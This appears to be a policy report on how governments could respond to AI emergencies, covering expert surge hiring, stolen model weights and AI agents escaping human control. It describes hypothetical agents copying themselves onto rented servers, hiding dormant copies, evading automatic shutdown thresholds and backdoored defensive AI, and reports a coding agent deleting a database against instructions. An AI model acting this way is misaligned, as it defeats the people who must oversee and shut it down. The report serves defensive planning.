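In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That could help in an emergency, because the president would have AI testers nearby, whereas Kan had nobody near him who could explain the reactors. But critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, and the dispute over the oil figures suggests that this worry is reasonable. One safeguard would be for the testers to send their written estimates, including the worst case, to the White House, the FBI, CISA and the other responding agencies at the same time.

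Britain is better placed. The AI Security Institute's budget is around $80 million a year, and it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The staff routinely test frontier models, but they are researchers and would need emergency managers to work with. They would also depend on American companies for the logs and weights of most of the models they might have to investigate.

CISA has far more people, though few of them specialise in AI. Its last reported workforce was 2,389, down from about 3,300 in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. In June the Homeland Security secretary said he wanted to rebuild it with some 600 hires over about 12 months or longer, while the president's budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more positions. Even with all 600 hires, CISA would be about 300 people short of its earlier size. By September roughly 250 prospective employees had tentative offers and were waiting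 for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The support offices that process clearances were overworked, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The intelligence agencies probably have more relevant talent than any of these, but outsiders can't tell how much. The National Security Agency has an AI Security Center, and the CIA has a centre that follows foreign technology. Both would be useful if a stolen model turned up abroad. The Energy Department's national laboratories also have AI researchers, supercomputers and staff with clearances. One interviewee told O'Brien and colleagues that the laboratories had more expertise than people generally realise. Their work on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill showed that they can respond to an unfamiliar emergency at short notice.

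### Bringing people in from outside

Most AI security experts work outside government, and hiring hundreds of them permanently would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore looked at surge capacity. They asked practitioners for scenarios that could happen within two to five years and selected seven in which outside experts would make a substantial difference.

Two of the scenarios involve defence. In one, a public model pieces together secrets about American spy satellites from unclassified sources. In the other, a military warning system raises false alarms and presents them as though human analysts had checked them. The cyber scenarios are a hidden backdoor in an AI system that protects the power grid, and an American AI espionage agent that escapes a test and spreads across the internet. The remaining three are the theft and publication of a model that is good at biological design,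 an attack with a pathogen developed using a jailbroken model, and a drug company's AI agent that designs a poison and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

The researchers did not estimate how likely any of these scenarios was, but the list shows which skills are needed repeatedly. Nearly every scenario calls for people who can test models, and several call for people who can trace data or understand how groups of agents interact. In every case, the government would want these experts within days or weeks.

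American law provides several ways to bring such people in. The table covers the routes that seem most useful.

| Route | Who can come | Likely speed | Who pays | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Usually 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Negotiable | No staff from for-profit companies; the employer can end the assignment at any time |
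| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | Potentially quick, but internal reviews can slow it | Government, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or the expert works unpaid | May not do the work of the agency's regular employees |
| "Critical hiring need" appointment, under rules called Schedule A | Anyone | Conceivably days or a couple of weeks | Government | 60 days in any 12 months |
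| Order under an existing contract | The contractor's staff | A few weeks to two months | Government | May not take decisions reserved for officials |

The third route looks fast enough, but the estimate is of how fast it could conceivably be, and hiring under Schedule A usually takes weeks or months. The expert might also need a security clearance. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. GAO found that the average time for an initial Top Secret clearance increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. A 60-day appointment could end before the clearance was granted.

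Clearances also exclude most foreign citizens, who earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Past drug use disqualifies or deters others. A government could partly solve this by splitting the work. A company's logs are not normally classified, so a team without clearances could read them and pass its findings to a smaller, cleared team that also sees the intelligence. Officials would need to plan this before an incident, because the logs are hard to share once someone has classified them.

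The study's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would keep their normal jobs but get clearances in advance, train together and be available for short periods. Their pay and job protection would be much like those of military reservists. The reserve could belong to the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or NIST. Other recommendations include an inventory of the experts each agency already has, faster clearances and contracts that keep specialists on call.

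A reserve would cut the delay most, because hiring and vetting would happen before the crisis. The main difficulty is that an AI emergency would also be an emergency for the reservists' employers. If a new attack worked against several frontier models, every developer would want to keep its best security staff just when the government needed them. Legal job protection wouldn't remove that pressure. A reserve should therefore include many people from universities, research centres and nonprofits, even though company engineers know the newest systems better.

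The government has adopted little of this so far. By July 2026 the Trump administration had an AI talent reserve, and Siskind (2026) asked in *China's Sputnik moment* whether it would succeed where an earlier one had stalled. A list of willing experts would be a start, but it would not be much use in the first week unless the experts already had clearances and had worked with the FBI and CISA.

### Advisers who own shares in the company

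Many engineers at AI companies hold shares or rights to shares. Federal criminal law bars government employees from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of an outside employer. An engineer with OpenAI shares could not normally advise the government on whether to shut down an OpenAI model. An engineer from a competitor might have the same problem, because a shutdown would send customers to the competitor.

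Short-term experts can serve as "special government employees" for up to 130 days a year. The rules for them are somewhat lighter, and they can keep drawing their company salary, but they still can't make decisions that affect their own finances unless the agency grants a waiver. Contractors largely fall outside these rules, so they are easier to use, but the government has to supply its own safeguards. Officials must also know enough to question a contractor's advice, or the contractor will in effect make the decision.

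A government would be foolish to respond to an incident without the developer's staff, who know how the model was trained and which unusual behaviour they have seen before. BP's engineers were indispensable for the same reason, and the government's mistake was to rely on the company for a number that affected how much trouble it was in. The developer's staff can explain the logs and carry out a fix, but someone else should estimate the damage and decide whether the fix has worked. Staff at a rival developer could repeat the tests, provided the government discloses their competing interest and does not rely on them alone.

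### Could AI systems fill the gap?

AI systems could do much of the reading. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, which would take one person more than 75 working years at one minute per transcript. AI could also help a small team write programs to search for copies of an agent, or run hundreds of repeat tests overnight.

Relying on the system under investigation is risky because it might miss the same warning signs it missed originally, or protect a copy of itself. Responders can reduce this risk by using models from at least two developers and by mixing in old transcripts with known problems to see how many each model catches. They should also have a model that runs on government computers, because ordering a developer to suspend its service could otherwise shut off the models doing the analysis. Some national laboratories already had access to OpenAI models in 2025, so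 this could build on existing arrangements.

This would ease the shortage of experts considerably but do less to resolve disagreement among them. The argument over the hydrogen bubble was about a point of chemistry that other specialists could check within a day or two. Experts on loss of control disagree about which warning signs matter at all, as Somani and colleagues found, and a fast model can produce a confident answer without settling the question. Each side should at least write down its estimate, the assumption behind it and what evidence would change its mind, so that the person in charge can see where they differ.

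Officials would still face some choices even if the experts agreed. During the oil spill, chemists could estimate how much oil the dispersants would keep off the coast and how much more would mix into deep water, but they could not determine from chemistry whether marshes mattered more than life on the seabed. Grid operators face a similar choice in the backdoor scenario. They suspect that the AI system defending them is secretly ignoring some attacks, and a hostile state has just invaded an American ally. If they leave the system on, it may be hiding an attack, but turning it off would return them to a patchwork of older systems that can't spot threats across regions. An engineer might put the chance of a backdoor at 70%, but an elected leader or someone answerable to one should decide which risk of a blackout to accept.

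## What could a government do after model weights are stolen?

A government can do little to undo the theft of model weights, but it can stop the thief from taking more, make the stolen copy somewhat less useful and help likely victims protect themselves. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no documented case as of December 2025, and the AI espionage that governments and companies described in 2026 took other forms.

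### A theft that leaves the original behind

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original with the developer, and seizing one stolen copy doesn't prove that there are no others. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the government has few options once weights have spread, and that most preparation should go into prevention.

Theft of access is much easier to reverse than theft of weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet. They had used Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have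 disabled the copy by cutting off their access.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers, and they don't come with the weights. Others are trained into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons, and the thief can remove them with further training.

Copying the weights can be quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The transfer takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about 13 minutes at ten. A patient thief could spread it over 30 days at roughly 3 megabits per second, about the traffic of one person watching a video. Developers can slow theft by capping how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine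 days, which gives someone a chance to notice. Without a cap, the thief would probably finish before any official heard about it.

### What spies have taken so far

The known cases involve trade secrets and imitation. A court has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for China's benefit (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026). The documents included designs for custom hardware and software for training advanced models. Such documents could help a rival build a better model, but the rival would still have to train it.

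Most official statements in 2026 were about distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and using its answers to train another model. The new model imitates the original but is usually weaker. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of doing this on an industrial scale, WYSU (2026) reported. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said in a joint advisory that six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. China's embassy in Washington had denied the earlier accusations, saying Beijing takes intellectual property seriously.

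A government has more time to respond to distillation than to weight theft, because distillation takes millions of exchanges with the model and the developer can close the accounts involved. On 30 September, OpenAI announced on its *Security* page that it had disrupted one distillation campaign. Officials who call both "theft of AI" risk choosing the wrong response, since closing accounts does nothing about stolen weights.

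### How well do companies protect their weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, sets out five security levels for protecting model weights. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs and other groups without state backing. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers who work for governments.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying RAND had no access to Anthropic's internal systems. That objection is fair, but Anthropic's own risk report in August came to much the same conclusion. The company treated sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using chains of previously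 unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer could meet the standard of defending against them.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that better protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can reach. Mehta notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models. The companies have also been recruiting from US intelligence, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. But Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching level 5 would take more than five years. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells AI security services, so they have an interest in the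 answer, though independent reviewers checked the paper for RAND. For the next few years, a government should plan as if a capable state could steal a frontier model if it tried hard enough.

### The first hours

The developer has to confirm the theft, because it holds the logs. Engineers would check who read the files, how much data left the network and whether the thief also got any encryption keys. An encrypted file is useless without its key, and half a model is usually useless too. A break-in may also turn out to be harmless. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Investigators would need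 to rule out a friendly test like this one and the possibility that a model had copied itself.

Next, responders need to know which model was stolen, which may be one the public has never heard of. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that did noticeably better than its other models on many internal tasks. Staff were using it heavily, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A government might never have tested such a model. Even for a released model, published safety results can mislead, because testers often run the model with its safeguards on. The developer should test a version without safeguards, since the thief could soon have one.

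Preserving evidence and closing the access route can conflict. If engineers wipe and rebuild a compromised server, they lock the thief out but may destroy the only record of what was taken. If they leave it running so that the FBI can watch, the thief may take a second model. While a transfer is in progress, they should cut the connection at once and copy the server's memory and disks afterwards, because the thief may not have the whole file yet. Once the thief has the whole file, there is a better case for leaving the connection open for a few hours, provided the other models are safe.

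The FBI and the intelligence agencies would lead the effort to identify who stole the weights. Gekker and colleagues say that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations, often to a specific group, but finds it harder to produce proof that it can publish. The government can choose whom to warn without naming the thief publicly, but it will probably need to do so if it wants other countries to join sanctions.

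### What still helps once a copy exists

A foreign intelligence service would probably keep the weights secret, because a secret copy is worth more. It could use the model for hacking or to speed up its own AI research, and victims might never know. Criminals might instead publish the weights out of spite, for attention, or because the developer refused to pay a ransom. A developer that paid would have only the criminals' word that they had deleted every copy. After publication, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model within hours, and people would soon share versions without safeguards.

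| Measure | Who can act | If a state keeps the weights secret | If criminals publish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit computing power | Commerce Department, cloud companies, allied governments | Slows large-scale use, unless the state has its own data centres | Stops some users of commercial clouds |
| Remove public copies | Hosting sites, courts | Nothing to remove | Keeps the model from casual users for a while |
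| Warn defenders | CISA, intelligence agencies, the developer | Helps likely targets | Helps everyone, and is urgent |
| Speed up patches | Software makers, CISA, the developer | Closes holes before the thief finds them | The same, with less time |
| Sanctions or prosecution | Treasury and Justice Departments | May deter the next theft | May lead to arrests, but copies remain |
| Diplomatic or covert action | President, State Department, military and intelligence agencies | May limit how the state uses or shares the copy | Brings help from foreign police |

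Limits on computing power are better at preventing heavy use of a stolen model than at preventing any use. A single server with eight recent AI chips has more than a terabyte of fast memory, enough to run the trillion-weight model, and no export control will reliably keep one server away from a determined thief. Running thousands of copies at once, or training a successor, takes a large data centre, and there are fewer of those to watch. If the government has the power to order these limits, they could hold back a criminal group or a small state, but they would do much less against China.

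Patching looks like the most useful response, because the developer still has the model and can use it to find security holes in widely used software. The developer can then report them to the software's makers before the thief's copy finds the same ones. The thief needs time to get the model running, which may give defenders a head start of days or perhaps weeks. They won't fix everything, because two runs of the same model can find different flaws, and a hospital may be unable to update an old scanner. But each repair protects against any attacker, so patching is worth doing even if officials never learn who has the copy.

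Punishment is harder to judge. Gekker and colleagues find that the United States has never set out how it would respond to a theft of weights, and that no office is in charge of deciding. They propose a detailed internal policy, mostly classified, with a shorter and vaguer public warning. The warning might deter a state that otherwise expects no consequences, but only if the government issued it before the theft.

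The campaign against distillation gives some idea of how well existing tools work. After Kratsios's memo, the State Department told diplomats to raise the problem with foreign counterparts, according to TechRadar. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs. Just Security published a proposal for stronger measures, with the government using several existing legal powers and escalating in phases. According to CyberScoop, in September the three agencies were still describing distillation as the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. A copied frontier model would be worth more than an imitation, so a state would presumably accept harsher consequences for it.

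Covert action would be a poor way to destroy the stolen copy. US government hackers might wipe the servers running it, but the state that stole it would restore the file from a backup. The attack would also reveal that the US had access to those servers. Using that access to watch quietly could be more valuable, since it would show what that state was doing with the model.

Diplomacy may help, even with the government that stole the weights. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the foreign power uses the stolen model to build stronger systems without proper safeguards and loses control of them. Neither government wants that to happen or the weights to reach terrorists. The victim government might therefore have reason to warn the other about the model's dangerous behaviour. It would have to be careful, because advice on controlling the model would also help the other government use it.

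### When the thief works there

Gekker and colleagues warn that one compromised employee could take years of research in minutes, and the logs might show only someone with permission opening a file. An insider may also be working under a false identity. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at American companies, sometimes working through "laptop farms", where company laptops are kept in the United States and controlled from abroad.

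A government can respond more effectively to theft by an employee than by a foreign hacker, because investigators may be able to reach the employee. The stolen weights could be on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which can hold a terabyte. If the employee hasn't yet handed it over, an arrest and a search could recover the only stolen copy. This is probably the only kind of weight theft that a government could reverse, and the chance may last only a day or two.

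A worried manager could easily ruin the investigation by calling the suspected employee in for a talk. The company should go to the FBI first, then cut off the employee's access at the moment agents carry out the search. It should also check whether the employee acted alone, which is harder at companies where many people can reach the weights. The 2024 RAND report made reducing that number a priority. Gekker and colleagues propose adding government-style background checks on finances and foreign contacts, which ordinary employers' checks don't cover. These measures might prevent a theft, but they take too long to help during one.

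### How much should a warning reveal?

Defenders can't prepare for a threat they haven't heard of, but a detailed warning would reveal to the thief what investigators know. It might also reveal to other spies which company is vulnerable and what its best model can do. Gekker and colleagues describe a similar problem with deterrence, in which publicly calling AI systems strategic assets can advertise both their value and their weakness.

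The NSA faced a version of this choice when it warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. It did not publish the discoveries. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Organisations could follow that advice without knowing what the AI companies had found.

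A warning about a stolen model would be harder to write than one about a single software flaw, because no single repair protects against a model that can find many kinds of flaw. The government could send different warnings to different groups, since a vague notice telling every hospital to be careful would achieve very little. Other developers need to know at once how the thief got in, because the same route may work against them. Software makers need to know which specific flaws the model can find, and power companies and hospitals need to know which updates to install first. None of them needs to know the model's name or how investigators traced the theft.

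The case for secrecy weakens over time. If a state has the weights, officials might reasonably stay quiet for a few days while they trace the stolen copy and software makers prepare patches. They should set a date to review the decision, because a developer embarrassed by the theft and an agency protecting its sources would both find reasons to wait longer. If criminals have published the weights, secrecy would only delay defenders, because attackers already know.

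## What could a government do about AI agents acting outside human control?

A government's options depend mostly on where the agents are running. A developer can stop a misbehaving agent on its own servers. If agents have copied themselves onto machines they rented or broke into, responders have to find each copy and get each machine's owner to act. If the harm comes from thousands of AI systems reacting to one another, there may be no particular copy to remove.

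### Three situations

Agents have already misbehaved while running on their developers' servers, most visibly in the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026. Those agents accessed other people's systems, but the models apparently stayed where the companies could switch them off. In such a case, the government has little to do beyond checking that the company has stopped the agent and warning anyone it affected.

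Nobody has publicly reported a frontier model copying itself onto outside machines and keeping itself running there. Parts of this have happened separately. Agents have broken into outside systems, and researchers in Toronto have shown that freely available models can power a self-spreading worm. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, so switching off one data centre would not stop a model, even one that has not tried to escape.

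A severe case involving many interacting systems is also hypothetical, though something similar has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by 5 or 6% within minutes, and prices rebounded almost as fast. No program was designed to crash the market. The price of an important futures contract stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading in it for five seconds.

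### When does a malfunction become a loss of control?

Officials need to know whether an incident counts as loss of control before they can choose a response, and definitions disagree. In Apollo Research's playbook on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user told it not to change anything. This arguably counts under the EU's code of practice, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It doesn't count under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because the user could easily regain control.

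Two members of the US House proposed a broader definition in July 2026. Their AI Kill Switch Act would define a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). That could describe many ordinary software faults. A broad definition does little harm if it only determines what a company reports, but this one would also determine when Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*). This ability would be useful on a developer's own servers but would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

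Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, adapting a threshold that US agencies used in 2011 for cyberattacks on data. The evidence behind the scheme is thin. The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost.

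A dollar threshold is convenient, but it works badly for agents that are hard to remove and haven't yet done much damage. The researchers wanted to measure severity and persistence separately, but they used the same cost estimate for both. A few hundred copies of a model quietly renting servers might have cost nobody anything, so they would rate as a deviation, even if a week later nobody could remove them all.

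Most of the playbook's advice applies before an incident. It advises organisations to consider where they use an agent, what it can reach and what they allow it to do. For example, an agent that books hospital appointments needs access to the calendar but doesn't need to be able to change prescriptions. A hospital that had written this down would also know what to disconnect in an emergency. Stix and colleagues call for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, but they leave the contents to others.

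### Noticing, raising the alarm and containing

RAND's 2025 study, by Somani and colleagues, covers detection, escalation and containment in preparing for the emergency itself. They find that, for detection, everyone relies on pre-release tests and monitoring by developers, with few independent checks, and that open-weight models are harder to monitor.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* finds that developers' published safety frameworks disagree on when a warning sign should be reported to someone more senior. It proposes a scale of five warning levels, the lowest being normal operation with no signs of trouble in research, testing or use. A common scale would let a developer in California and an official in London describe an incident in the same terms. Governments would still have to decide what each level requires people to do.

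The most worrying finding from Somani and colleagues is that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In 2026 developers took weeks or months to notice much smaller incidents.

They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that governments track computing resources better. Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". Governments should consider mandatory reporting and set up protected channels for whistleblowers. Most of these measures would be worth taking even if no model ever escaped, but they are less helpful to an official who has to decide within hours what to shut down.

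### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework is more specific about that decision. Its first question is whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Extremely costly cases need a response plan, but no plan would help in an impossible case, so the only useful work is making such cases less likely beforehand. For example, power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no software can override, and robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. Responders would rarely know at the start which kind of case they faced, and should presumably act as if they could still regain control.

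Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. An accidental loss of control comes from how AI systems interact, or from people relying on them too heavily. As an early example of unplanned coordination, Gruetzemacher cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the OpenClaw agent software, both from January 2026.

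Circuit-breakers suit accidental cases. These are automatic interventions that engineers set up in advance and can reset quickly, such as stock exchanges halting trading after a steep fall or nuclear reactors shutting down when a reading leaves its safe range. Adversarial cases call for escalation, in which officials authorise each step deliberately, starting with the mildest that might work, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. An automatic pause is less suitable here because a capable adversary can learn its threshold and stay just below it.

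A circuit-breaker needs a measurement to trigger it and a way to stop the activity. A stock exchange has both, because it tracks prices and controls its own trading system. AI agents that deal with one another through dozens of companies' services have no equivalent of a share price, and no one company can pause them all. Circuit-breakers are therefore realistic inside a single bank or cloud company but much harder to build across an economy. They would also do little about overdependence, because people who are overdependent on AI systems can no longer manage when those systems are switched off.

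Gruetzemacher wants a breaker to disconnect the AI by default if someone tampers with the breaker. That is sensible for an agent that trades shares, but a hospital that relies on an AI to monitor patients would first need another way to monitor them.

The framework has three classes of containment for both kinds of incident.

| Class | Scale of containment | If an AI is resisting control | If the cause is accidental |
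|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local, up to one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic shut-offs, human approval of certain steps |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Cutting network links, denying computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Switching off power and production | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

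Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. The suggested threshold for each class is roughly the damage its measures would cause. This works if officials count the damage they expect, but they will act too late if they count only the damage already done. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $10 billion and the damage from the agents is doubling every day. When the damage reaches $10 billion, waiting one more day will add another $10 billion.

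Reconnecting everything too early would let the agents spread again, as with an ordinary computer infection, so Gruetzemacher puts a separate step, threat neutralisation, before governments lift any restrictions. After an accidental incident, this could be as simple as switching off the mechanism that let the agents coordinate. An adversarial AI might have hidden dormant copies, or split its weights among many people's devices and left behind a small program that monitors the news for signs that restrictions are ending. To guard against this, engineers could restart machines in a limited "safe mode" and inspect them before returning them to normal use. Replacing the affected equipment is the surest method, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to do so except after something close to an existential disaster.

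Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't cover how responders would detect or verify an incident, or how they would tell an accident from an adversary. The second omission matters a good deal because the choice between breakers and escalation depends on that distinction. In the first hour, the better course is probably to use whatever automatic pauses exist, since they can help in both cases, and to treat the AI as an adversary until there is evidence that it isn't one. The framework also includes little about international coordination, although Gruetzemacher accepts that no single country could manage a widely spread incident without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

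### A case in three countries

Suppose an American cloud company notices 40 accounts that were all opened over one weekend. Each is running the same very large file, the bills are paid on time, and nobody answers the company's emails. The company saves the contents of one server and asks the leading AI developers whether they recognise the file. One developer identifies it as a model it has never released.

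| Who | What they can switch off | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The original model and all access to it | Copies on other companies' machines |
| A cloud company | Accounts in its own data centres, including those abroad | Other companies' machines |
| Banks and payment firms | The money paying for servers | Hijacked machines, which cost the agents nothing |
| Owners of hijacked machines | Their own equipment, once someone tells them | Everything else |
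| A national government | Whatever its own law lets it order | Machines abroad, without that country's help |

The developer can immediately stop the original model and close the route by which the file left, which prevents more copies from leaving that way but does not affect those already outside. It is still unclear whether the model got out by itself or a thief took it. Engineers can look for a person sending it instructions, but finding no one would not rule out theft, because a thief could have given it instructions once and never contacted it again.

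The developer then tells other cloud companies what to look for. A German company and a Malaysian one find matching accounts, which brings the total to 300 servers. If the American company closes its 40 accounts right away, the other copies may notice and move. But if the copies are doubling every 12 hours, waiting a day to find more of them would let the 300 servers grow to 1,200.

The copies also need money. If a suitable server rents for $20 an hour, 300 of them cost $144,000 a day. Payment firms could slow the spread by freezing the accounts involved, though this too might alert the agents. For agents that rent their computers, money may be easier to cut off than any of the five kinds of infrastructure that Gruetzemacher's framework targets.

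The companies should probably aim to suspend every known account at the same moment, within hours, even though they will miss some. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which an escaped model is capable but still depends on machines that people can identify. Acting within that period is more important than locating every copy.

An American cloud company can suspend an account in its German data centre from its headquarters, so borders are not always an obstacle. The Malaysian company is harder to enlist because it may have no dealings with the developer and no particular reason to trust a call from Washington. Malaysia's government might also wonder whether the agents are an American intelligence operation. In a simulated crisis described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants likewise found that other countries' responses would depend on proper attribution of the attack.

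The companies should freeze the servers rather than wipe them, because the data on them may reveal where other copies are. After the suspension, the main unknown is how many copies are on hijacked machines. Few home computers could run a full-size frontier model, which needs a powerful server, but a university laboratory's server might be able to.

Two teams searching independently could estimate how many copies remain, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 60 hijacked machines, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the machines on the first team's list, so its 50 machines are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 75. Together the teams have found 70, leaving about five. The estimate assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. Both teams would miss a dormant copy that sends no traffic, so the true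 number could be higher.

Owners then have to clean or replace the hijacked machines, and anyone whose passwords or keys the agents used has to change them. Cloud companies can restore services in stages while watching for new accounts that fit the same pattern. Nobody will be able to prove that the last copy is gone, so an official will have to decide when the remaining risk is small enough to lift the restrictions, and should say in advance what evidence would justify reimposing them.

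Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that an incident would require restrictions at only two or three data centres, and expects a jump from one data centre to something much wider. In this case the response involves three countries but closes only a few hundred accounts, which is less disruptive than shutting down one large data centre. The companies could not limit the closures in this way if they were unable to tell the agents' accounts from their customers'. If the agents had taken over accounts belonging to hospitals and banks, a company might have to close a whole region of its cloud.

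### The last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It covers only global measures that the country could take alone and at short notice. It leaves out more local steps, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, which would often do less harm when officials know their target.

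One option is to release defensive AI. Some programs would find and delete the rogue AI, while others would copy themselves to use up the computing power it needs. This would do less damage than the alternatives, and a government could give its programs whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. But nobody has built such a tool for this purpose. Under tight human control it might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and with enough freedom to succeed it could become dangerous itself. Self-spreading software can also go further than its makers intend, as the 2017 NotPetya attack on Ukraine did when it spread to companies around the world.

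Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, would use hunters later, to remove an AI that other measures had already contained. That seems better, because there would be more time to watch what the hunters do.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI agent to spread and coordinate, but would not remove them. The internet has no central switch, so a shutdown would need many organisations in many countries to act together, and a capable AI might still find other routes. A shutdown would also disrupt payments, traffic control and public safety services, and responders would have to find the remaining copies without using the internet.

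The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer found the effect on an AI highly uncertain, partly because buildings shield the equipment inside them and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Power grids are more exposed, so the pulse might harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

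None of these measures is dependable, and Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking through how they would work. The paper considers prevention more promising, along with coordination that countries agree on before a crisis. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment could also deter an AI from trying to take control, particularly if a country had stored enough food and backup power to survive its own shutdown. The stores would be useful in many disasters, but the deterrence is speculative, because an AI capable enough to need deterring would probably recognize that containment was unlikely to work.

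### Is ordinary security enough?

A sceptic could reasonably say that this is a familiar problem and doesn't need such an elaborate answer. Agents need servers, passwords, network connections and money, and security teams already know how to take these away. Frontier models also need unusually powerful machines, which should make them easier to find than an ordinary virus. After the Conficker worm began infecting millions of computers in 2008, security firms, internet bodies and governments worked together across many countries to cut its operators off from the infected machines. Much of Apollo Research's advice, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, is already standard security practice.

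The worst scenarios also assume abilities that models may not have. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. But that judgement rests on evidence from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

Somani and colleagues accept that firewalls and malware detection are essential but say that they "may be insufficient". There are good reasons to agree. Conficker-infected machines were still turning up years after the main response, even though a worm can't plan how to come back. Human hackers can adapt, but unlike AI agents, they need sleep and can be arrested. Defenders may also be relying on the same model that escaped, and ordinary procedures for a virus don't include checking whether that model can still be trusted.

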